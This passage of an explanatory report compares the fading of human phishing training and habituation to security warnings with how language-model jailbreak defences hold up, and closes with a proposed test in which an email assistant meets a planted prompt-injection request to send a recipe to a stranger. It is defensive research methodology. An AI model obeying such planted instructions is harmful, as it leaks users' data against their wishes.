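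For a fair comparison, researchers would have to train each defence on the same model and remove the same tactic from every training set, including any examples that a language model generates. They would then adjust the defences so that each refuses the same share of harmless prompts, and give attackers the same time and information against each one. The AlphaSteer experiment did part of this for one defence, by testing it on attack families that its training data did not yet include.

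## How human phishing training fades and transfers

Researchers have been testing people's responses to deceptive emails since about 2004, long before developers began training language models against jailbreaks. To get a password, money or access to a computer, a phishing attacker poses as someone the recipient trusts. Many employers send staff harmless simulated phishing emails and record who clicks. They often combine this with embedded training, in which anyone who clicks immediately sees a page explaining the mistake.

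Suppose the soup chain sends its cooks a fake parcel notice, and those who click see a page about suspicious sender addresses. The next month it sends a fake email about holiday pay, and fewer cooks click. The training may have worked, or the second email may have been less convincing. To find out which, the chain would have to send the same emails to an untrained group. Even if the training worked, the chain would need later tests to see how long the effect lasts, and tests with unfamiliar emails to see whether it carries over to them.

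### Short-term gains

Baki and Verma (2021), in *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies*, reviewed 82 papers and found that almost all the studies of training reported better detection. They combined ten of these studies using Hedges' g, which is roughly:

g = (average score with training − average score without it) / standard deviation of the scores

The effect size (g) of training was 0.68 for emails and 1.68 for fake websites. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.68 means the average trained person does better than about 75% of untrained people.

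That is a large effect, but in many of the studies participants knew they were looking for phishing, so they paid more attention than someone clearing an inbox at work would. Some comparison groups had received an older kind of training instead of none. More than half of the 82 papers left out figures that Baki and Verma needed to combine results.

### How long the effect lasts

The four retention studies in the review contradict one another. In one, 353 schoolchildren aged 8 to 13 did better straight after a 40-minute presentation, but the effect was gone after four weeks. Another study found no loss after one week, and a third found that people were more likely to fall for phishing in the second week than in the first. In the fourth, training had no detectable effect after ten days but did have one after 63. Baki and Verma suggest that differences between the participants, who included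 children, university students and the general public, may explain some of the disagreement.

Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, followed one training programme until its effect wore off. A German state surveying office gave all its staff a three-to-four-hour tutorial on phishing, passwords and general security. The researchers then asked a different group of employees at each interval to judge 20 email screenshots, half of them phishing. They analysed answers from 409 people.

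They measured how well people could tell the two kinds of email apart:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of phishing emails that a person identifies, F is the share of legitimate emails that they wrongly flag, and z converts each share to a position on a bell curve. Someone who identifies 80% of the phishing emails and wrongly flags 20% of the legitimate ones has a d′ of 1.68. If they become more suspicious and flag 95% of the phishing emails and 60% of the legitimate ones, they catch more phishing, but their d′ falls to 1.39.

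Scores were significantly above their pre-tutorial level immediately after the tutorial and four months later, but not after six or eight months. A follow-up, *Phishing awareness and education* by Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues, found a significant improvement at five months and recommends a reminder closer to six months than to four.

The tutorial's effect on staff had probably weakened after six months, but it may not have disappeared. The six-month result compares 72 people tested before the tutorial with 37 tested six months after it. With groups that small, a statistical test would miss a true improvement of 0.4 standard deviations about half the time.

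At six months, Reinheimer and colleagues gave other groups one of four reminders: a text, a shorter text, a video or interactive examples. At twelve months, the groups given the video or the interactive examples still scored significantly higher than staff had before the tutorial. The office decided to send both to all employees every six months. The screenshots used the same kinds of trick that the tutorial had taught, so the study measures memory for known tricks better than resistance to new ones.

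### Two trials at a large company

Screenshot tests can't show what people do when they are busy and don't expect a test. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) studied 14,733 employees of a large company over 15 months. Each employee received eight simulated phishing emails. Only a randomly chosen half saw a training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password.

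The group with training did worse, taking 2,730 dangerous actions (about 4.6% of the emails sent) compared with 2,155 (about 3.7%) in the other group. More of its members also clicked on two or more emails, 801 compared with 647. In the same trial, warnings above the emails cut dangerous actions by about two thirds.

The training page may have given people a false sense of security. In a survey afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said it made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 of the 1,000 employees invited completed the survey, so this explanation is tentative. The training was also voluntary, so the result may not apply to mandatory courses.

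*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) reports a shorter trial designed to separate the content of training from its effect as a reminder. The researchers sent three simulated phishing emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees, randomly divided into nine groups of about 500. Some employees saw the usual training page, some received a link to it the next morning, and some received only a "deterrent" email, also sent to their manager, warning that a second failure would lead to compulsory training. The control group received no feedback on its mistakes.

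The table covers employees who entered their details in response to at least one email.

| What happened after a mistake | Employees who made one | Fell for two emails | Fell for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page at once | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Training page the next day | 146 | 13.7% | 0.0% |
| Deterrent email only | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Training page and deterrent email | 143 | 13.3% | 0.7% |

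All four treatments did significantly better than the control. For the immediate training page, the clearest difference was that one person fell for all three emails, compared with ten in the control group. The deterrent email worked about as well as the page, though it taught nothing about phishing. Lain and colleagues conclude that training helps by reminding people of the threat.

Interviews with 25 employees support this. Most of those who had seen the page closed it without reading it, and many said the reminder was the useful part. As the earlier survey had suggested, a few had mistaken the page for software protecting them from a real attack.

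However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reminder, because no group received a reminder without a lesson or a threat. The deterrent may have worked because employees didn't want their manager to hear of another mistake. The groups were also too small to show that training and deterrents are equally effective. Even so, the results give little reason to think that the content mattered much. They might also explain why the 2021 trial found no benefit, since its emails came further apart and the effect of a reminder might have faded between them.

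### The hospital trial

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a trial of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health. Staff received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. The hospital system randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of embedded training or to a control group, with about 3,950 people in each. Those in the control group who clicked saw an ordinary error page.

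The average failure rate across the study's ten emails was 1.7 percentage points lower with training than without it. The control group averaged about 13.8%, so training prevented roughly one failure in eight.

This measures the value of running the programme, which can be much smaller than the effect on a person who sees the training. Only people who clicked saw the training, about 10% in a typical month. If 30% of a group had seen the training and it had cut their failure rate from 14% to 8%, the whole group's rate would have fallen by only 1.8 percentage points.

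But more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff formally completed fewer than 24% of them. Staff who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to fail later tests, though people who finish a course may be more careful to begin with. Static training gave a page of advice without exercises, and staff who completed more sessions of it were more likely to fail later tests.

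The hospital also required all staff to take a general security course every year, so even the control group had some training. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between failing a test and how long ago staff had taken this course. They take this as evidence that the course didn't help, because earlier studies suggest that any benefit should have faded over the year. But a lasting benefit could also explain the result, and the trial had no group that never took the course.

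### A 52% fall without an untrained group

Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, report a much larger improvement. They sent more than 13,000 simulated phishing emails to over 1,300 employees of 20 related companies during 2024. Anyone who fell for one had to complete a short course. The emails' success rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months, and the researchers report a 52% reduction in susceptibility within six to eight months.

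This study can't show that compulsory training works better than voluntary training, though it may, because all the employees were in the training programme and there was no untrained group to compare them with. Other things also changed during the year. The companies held general security sessions in June and October, and the lowest rate, 2.8%, came in August, when many employees were on holiday. The rate also depended on when people joined, since new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce during hiring periods but accounted for about a quarter of the successful attacks.

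The most successful of the 31 email templates fooled 36% of recipients, and two fooled nobody. Over the year, a fake request to update personal information succeeded 10.8% of the time and a password reset 6.2%, an average of 8.5%. A Halloween raffle succeeded 5.5% of the time and a sign-in alert 2.9%, an average of 4.2%. Switching from the first pair to the second could therefore produce the whole fall even if employees behaved no differently. These rates may reflect some training, so the example shows only that the choice of emails could matter that much.

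Tóth and colleagues partly address this concern. They labelled each email by features such as urgency, personal details and the emotion it appealed to, and found that success rates fell at a similar pace for emails with each feature. But the labels don't capture difficulty well. An email about a careers site and an invitation to register for "CorporateGPT" had identical labels, yet the first succeeded 7.3% of the time and the second 0.5%.

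They also report that about 70% of the employees who fell for one email didn't fall for another, and attribute this to the feedback. But most people would avoid a second mistake even if they learned nothing. If each employee received ten emails and had a 5.1% chance of falling for each (the study's average), about 41% would fall for at least one, and 78% of those would fall for only one.

### Why click rates need a measure of difficulty

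Comparing failure rates over time can be misleading when the emails differ. In the hospital's control group, which received no embedded training, 31.0% of members failed on an email about vacation policy and 1.6% failed on one about an Outlook password. An employer that sent the first email in January and the second in June could report a 95% drop in its failure rate even if employees had learned nothing.

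A control group largely solves this problem within a trial, because trained and untrained people receive the same emails. Sending the emails to different people in different orders also helps, and the hospital and the company in the 2021 study both did this. Neither method lets an employer compare its click rate with another company's, or with its own rate from a year when it used different emails.

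NIST's Phish Scale rates how hard a phishing email is for people to detect. A rater counts the cues that could give the email away, such as spelling mistakes or an odd sender address, and judges how well its story fits the recipients' work. An email with few cues and a story that fits their work is hard to detect. A 10% click rate on such an email may be a better result than 5% on one full of mistakes.

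The rating also counts an email as easier to spot if staff have had training or warnings about the same story. This helps explain a click rate, but a tester measuring the effect of training should leave this part out. Otherwise, the trained group's email will be rated as easier, and the comparison will hide some of the benefit of training.

The scale still depends on the rater's judgement. Two of the hospital's emails were about staff benefits, but the one about vacation policy fooled four times as many people as the one about enrolling in benefits. A rater who knew only the topics might have expected similar results.

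### Transfer to unfamiliar messages

None of these field trials varied how closely the test emails resembled the training, but they give some indirect evidence about transfer because people usually received a different email after each mistake. The hospital's average gain of 1.7 points therefore mostly measures how well training carried over to other messages. It can't show whether people learned little, or learned a lot about one email and failed to apply it to the next.

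The benefit varied between emails but did not rise or fall with their difficulty. The table gives the failure rates for seven of the ten emails, with a simple average for the four trained groups.

| Subject of the email | No embedded training | Embedded training |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Login problem | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Enrolling for benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
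| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Training cut failures by about two thirds on the login problem email and hardly at all on the vacation policy email. But the dress code email was nearly as hard as the vacation policy one, and training lowered its failure rate by almost three percentage points. The benefit also differed between emails on similar topics, such as the two about accounts. The small difference on the Outlook email could be due to chance, since only about 16 people in the control group failed.

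Two of the four kinds of training gave general advice, and two explained the warning signs in the email that the person had just clicked on. The average failure rate was about 12% for all four. If the specific explanations had taught people only about that email, the general advice should have worked better on later ones. However, most people closed the page within seconds, so the difference in content had little chance to affect the results.

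Training a general habit may carry over better than teaching a list of signs. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a 2017 field experiment by Jensen and colleagues with 355 university students and staff. Some learned mindfulness techniques, such as pausing to think about the request in a message, while others received more rules for spotting phishing. Ten days later, the mindfulness group was less likely to fall for an email request for university login details than either the group with extra rules or a group with no training. The experiment used a single test email, so it doesn't show whether the advantage would hold for unfamiliar kinds of message.

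To measure transfer directly, the soup chain could train one group of cooks on parcel notices and another on holiday-pay emails, leave a third untrained, and send all three a new holiday-pay email. The share of the benefit that carries over from parcel notices is:

transfer = (u − a) / (u − b)

Here u is the click rate in the untrained group, a is the rate among cooks trained on parcel notices, and b is the rate among those trained on holiday-pay emails. If u is 20%, a is 17% and b is 10%, then 30% of the benefit carries over. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 20% and 17%, the chain would need about 2,600 cooks in each group.

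## Habituation to warnings, and how far the comparison with models goes

A cook can remember every sign of a fake parcel notice and still click on one. Suppose the soup chain's mail program puts the same yellow banner on every email from outside the company. After a few weeks, the cook no longer reads it. Psychologists call this habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps happening without consequence. A language model also meets the same attacks repeatedly, so it may seem that a model can get used to them too.

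### Habituation, forgetting and fatigue

Habituation is a simple form of learning. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, describe it as filtering out stimuli that have not led to anything relevant in the past. It happens without awareness, which separates it from habit, a learned action that a cue triggers.

In habituation, a person learns to ignore a stimulus, so forgetting what they learned brings the response back. After two weeks' holiday, the cook might therefore be a little worse at recalling the signs of phishing but more likely to notice the yellow banner.

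Fatigue weakens responses to everything, while habituation weakens them only to the repeated stimulus and others like it. Researchers can tell the two apart by presenting a new stimulus. In *Auditory habituation to simple tones*, adults' brain responses shrank over five identical tones and grew again when the pitch changed. The adults didn't show dishabituation, a related sign in which a strong new stimulus also brings back the response to the old one.

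*Learning in Plants*, a review that covers habituation in general, lists several other signs. Habituation is faster when the stimulus is weak or comes at short intervals, and the response recovers after a long break. The decline is also steep at first and then levels off:

r(n) = r∞ + (r₁ − r∞)e^(−k(n − 1))

Here r(n) is the response to the nth presentation, r∞ is the level at which it settles, and k is the rate of decline. Suppose the cook looks at the first banner for four seconds and eventually settles at one second. If k is 0.7, the cook looks at the second banner for about 2.5 seconds and the third for about 1.7.

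### Five days of warnings in a brain scanner

Early studies of computer warnings inferred habituation from behaviour. In one online experiment that Vance and colleagues summarise, only 14% of people immediately noticed that the text of a repeated dialog box had changed.

Later researchers used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in the brain as a sign of nerve activity. In *Users Aren't (Necessarily) Lazy*, Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2014) found that activity in visual areas fell sharply as people saw the same images again, and fell more for security warnings than for pictures of ordinary software. They concluded that habituation comes from how the brain works and not from laziness or carelessness. In a second study, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) found that the drop was already large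 at the second exposure, according to an abstract reproduced on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog (2015).

The same group designed "polymorphic" warnings, which look different each time but keep the same message. In *From Warning to Wallpaper* (2016), Anderson, Vance and colleagues scanned the brains of 25 people and tracked the mouse movements of another 80 who used their own computers. In both experiments, people habituated less to the polymorphic warnings than to ordinary ones.

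Those experiments couldn't show what happens over several days. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned 15 people aged 19 to 29 at the same time each day for five consecutive days, while a camera tracked their eyes. Each day, the participants saw 20 warnings four times in the same form and 20 others in four forms: with a symbol, on a red background, jiggling, and growing in size. They also saw new pictures of ordinary software each day, which helped the researchers separate habituation from tiredness.

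People's eyes paused on an average of 9.1 spots per warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, the number fell by about 0.25 with each repetition, or roughly 0.76 from the first viewing to the fourth. It rose by about 0.37 overnight, so a night without warnings reversed about half of the day's decline. Brain activity also recovered overnight, although the recovery was no longer statistically significant on the fifth day.

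Changing the warnings' appearance slowed the loss of eye pauses by about a third within a day and by about a fifth across the week, but did not stop it. It did not improve overnight recovery either.

The participants saw 160 warnings a day for three seconds each, far more than people see at work. The experiment also measured only attention, and a person might just glance at a warning because they recognise it and have already decided to obey.

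### Three weeks in an app store

To measure what people do, Vance and colleagues built an app store for Android phones and asked students to install and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data, and the students had to pass a quiz on this list before starting. The students believed that the store had no connection with the researchers.

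The analysis covered 102 students, who saw an average of 4.7 permission warnings a day. About a third of the warnings included a forbidden permission. The share of risky apps rejected fell from 87% to 55% among the 55 students whose warnings always looked the same, and from 87% to 76% among the 47 whose warnings kept changing.

The researchers fitted a statistical model to these decisions. Leaving out the effect of rest, its estimate for unchanging warnings is:

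log[q / (1 − q)] = 2.08 − 0.027n

Here q is the chance that a student rejects a risky app, and n is the number of warnings seen so far. After 71 warnings, about what the average student saw in three weeks, q is 54%. With changing warnings, the coefficient of n was 0.012, less than half its size with unchanging warnings. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of rejection, but this estimate is uncertain.

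Forgetting probably doesn't explain the fall. At the end, students rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.0 for the safe ones. They still knew which permissions were risky but acted on that knowledge less often. Lain and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about phishing, which they consider more a problem of attention than of knowledge.

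Another explanation is what Vance and colleagues call "crying wolf". Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have decided that the warnings were exaggerated. Installing a risky app was equally harmless in both groups, so this doesn't easily explain the 21-point difference between them at the end. But it could explain much of the 11-point fall among students who saw changing warnings, and a similar part of the larger fall in the other group. Another 32 students dropped out early. If the changing warnings annoyed the less careful ones into leaving, the benefit of changing them would look larger than it was.

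### From ordinary notifications to security warnings

People can also be habituated to a warning they have never seen. In the 2019 conference paper *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested whether habituation spreads from routine notifications to security warnings that look like them.

They paid 600 people to sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, a box showed the person's score, and they had to click "continue" to dismiss it. Some people saw a security message after the first picture, before any of these boxes. Others saw one after the fifteenth picture, when they had dismissed 14 boxes. Each person saw only one of four security messages or, to test for fatigue, a picture of a yellow duck.

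The table gives the approximate share who clicked through each security message, calculated from the reported odds.

| Message | Resemblance to the score box | Shown at the start | Shown after 14 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share your location | Closest | 25% | 46% |
| Install a browser extension | Close | 25% | 39% |
| Open a spreadsheet with macros | Slight | 13% | 8% |
| Save a program file | Slight | 3% | 3% |

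The location result is fairly clear, but the extension result is weaker because its margin of error includes zero. People responded to the duck about as quickly after 14 boxes as at the start, so fatigue probably didn't cause the change.

The role of resemblance is less certain, because the messages also differed in content. Saving an unknown program may alarm people more than sharing a location does. Responses to the program message also became about half a second faster after 14 boxes. The paper treats this as no change, although the difference is statistically significant by its figures (p = 0.021). Showing the same message in two designs, one like the score box and one unlike it, would be a cleaner test of resemblance.

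Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025) report three more experiments, two in the field and one with fMRI, in a journal article with the same main title. They found that habituation spread less when warnings looked different from notifications or required a different response. They argue that habituation can spread even when a person consciously knows the difference.

### Comparing people and models cause by cause

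These experiments didn't involve language models, so any comparison with models is an inference from how people and models work. A defence that did well in January can do badly in June for three reasons, only one of which applies to both people and models.

| Cause | In a person | In a model with fixed weights and a new conversation | Nearest equivalent in a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Knowledge fades over weeks or months | Doesn't happen | Later training can weaken refusals |
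| Habituation | Attention to a repeated signal falls and partly recovers with rest | Doesn't happen | Earlier messages can change later answers in the same conversation |
| A changed threat | A new trick falls outside what the person learned | Happens | The same |

The first two causes don't apply to a model with fixed weights. In the app store experiment, a student's chance of accepting a risky app rose from 13% to 45% when the warnings stayed the same. Suppose the soup chatbot has a 13% chance of revealing the leek recipe when a customer pastes in the ship's-cook scene. If each customer starts a new conversation and the chain doesn't change the chatbot, the chance is still 13% for the thousandth customer. To claim that a model had habituated, a tester would have to show that the attack's success rate per attempt had risen.

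Later training resembles forgetting in that the model stops refusing something it used to refuse. But a model loses nothing through time alone, even after a year in storage, whereas an afternoon of fine-tuning can undo a refusal. The developer can also restore the old weights, which isn't possible with a person's memory or habits.

A long conversation is a model's closest equivalent to a working day full of warnings. It can strengthen or weaken the model's defence, but the effect disappears completely in a new conversation, whereas the people in the scanner recovered only about half of their lost attention overnight.

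A new trick can work on both people and models, even if neither has become worse at detecting the old ones. So when a fixed defence misses more attacks as the months go by, the reason is that the attacks have changed, not that the model has become used to them.

### Varied warnings and varied attacks

Varying the warnings helped people keep rejecting risky apps, and training on varied attacks can help a model refuse new ones. Variety helps for different reasons in the two cases.

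The students already knew which permissions to reject. Changing the colour or movement of a warning made them more likely to look at it, but taught them nothing more about permissions. The warnings had to keep changing for as long as the students were making decisions, so the researchers introduced new variations every four days to keep the warnings novel.

Varied attacks do change what a model learns, because they rule out narrow rules such as refusing any prompt that mentions a ship's cook. The benefit stays in the weights after training ends, without further variation.

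Repetition also affects the students and models in opposite ways. Seeing the same warning many times made the students less likely to act on it. Training a model many times on the same attack and refusal makes it more likely to refuse that attack, though this may do little to help it refuse other attacks.

The spread of habituation to new warnings has a closer parallel in models. People treated a new warning like the score box because it looked similar, and a model may treat a new prompt like a training example because the wording is similar. But while a software company can make its warnings stand out, a model developer can't do the same for attacks, because the attacker controls how they look and can make them resemble ordinary emails. The developer has to rely on training data in which appearance is a poor guide to whether a prompt contains an attack.

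### What each side suggests for practice

Staff need reminders about phishing because their knowledge of it fades within months, but they also need fewer warnings because they pay less attention to warnings the more they see. Adding another banner after every incident may improve neither their knowledge nor their attention. It makes more sense to keep warnings for real risks, make them look different from any routine message, and change their appearance from time to time.

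A developer gets more from rerunning old attacks after each round of training, testing late in long conversations as well as at the start, and adding new attacks to the training data than from pausing a chatbot between attacks or rewording its safety instructions every week. The experiments on people give no reason to take either of the last two measures with a model.

Habituation can still weaken a model's defences by affecting the people who use or monitor it. Some assistants ask the user to approve an action, such as sending an email. A user who approves 50 harmless actions a day may stop reading the requests, and may then approve an action caused by a planted instruction just as quickly. Staff who review a detector's alarms face a similar problem when most of the alarms are false. Both examples are inferences from the warning studies, which didn't test approval requests or alarm queues.

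### How to look for habituation in a model

A test of habituation in models would match the human experiments more closely if it repeated a warning and presented the attack only at the end. Pasting the same jailbreak into a conversation many times would be a poor test, because each attempt adds an attack and an answer to the context, and any change could come from the model imitating its earlier answers.

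Suppose the soup chain's email assistant reads a series of emails in one conversation. The program puts the same notice before each one, saying that the email comes from outside and may contain instructions to ignore. The first n emails are harmless. The last contains a planted request to send the leek soup recipe to a stranger. In a control series, the emails are the same, but the notice appears only before the last one. The measure of habituation is then:

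H(n) = ASR after n earlier notices − ASR after n emails without notices

The tester would run the experiment with n at 0, 5, 20 and 80, keeping the weights and settings fixed and turning off any memory between conversations. When n is 0, the two series are identical and H should be close to zero. Both series contain the same emails, so if H rises with n, the notice is losing its effect through repetition. The repeated notices make one series longer, so the control needs neutral text of the same length in their place. A third series with no notices would show whether the notice protects the assistant at all, which it must do before repetition can weaken its effect.

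A rise in H would not be enough to call the effect habituation-like. The tester should also check for the signs that psychologists look for:

- **Specificity:** a notice with new wording and layout before the last email should restore some of the protection.
- **Recovery:** so should a run of emails without notices between the repeated ones and the last. Starting a new conversation doesn't count, because it resets the model whatever the cause.
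- **Spread:** the effect should carry over from routine notices, such as "this email has an attachment", to a security notice in the same format, and less to one in a different format.

The tester would need about 200 conversations in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in ASR from 10% to 20%. These should use different emails and planted requests, because repeated runs of one conversation would mostly show how the model responds to that conversation.

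The "crying wolf" explanation applies here too. After 80 harmless emails with the same notice, a model could reasonably infer that the notice is a poor sign of danger. Another version of the experiment could put planted instructions in some of the earlier emails and show the notice only before those. The tester would supply the assistant's earlier replies, all of which ignore the instructions, so that the model had no bad example to copy. If the notice kept its effect in this version but lost it in the original series, the model would be responding to how well the notice predicts an attack. If the notice lost its effect equally in both, repetition alone would be the better explanation.
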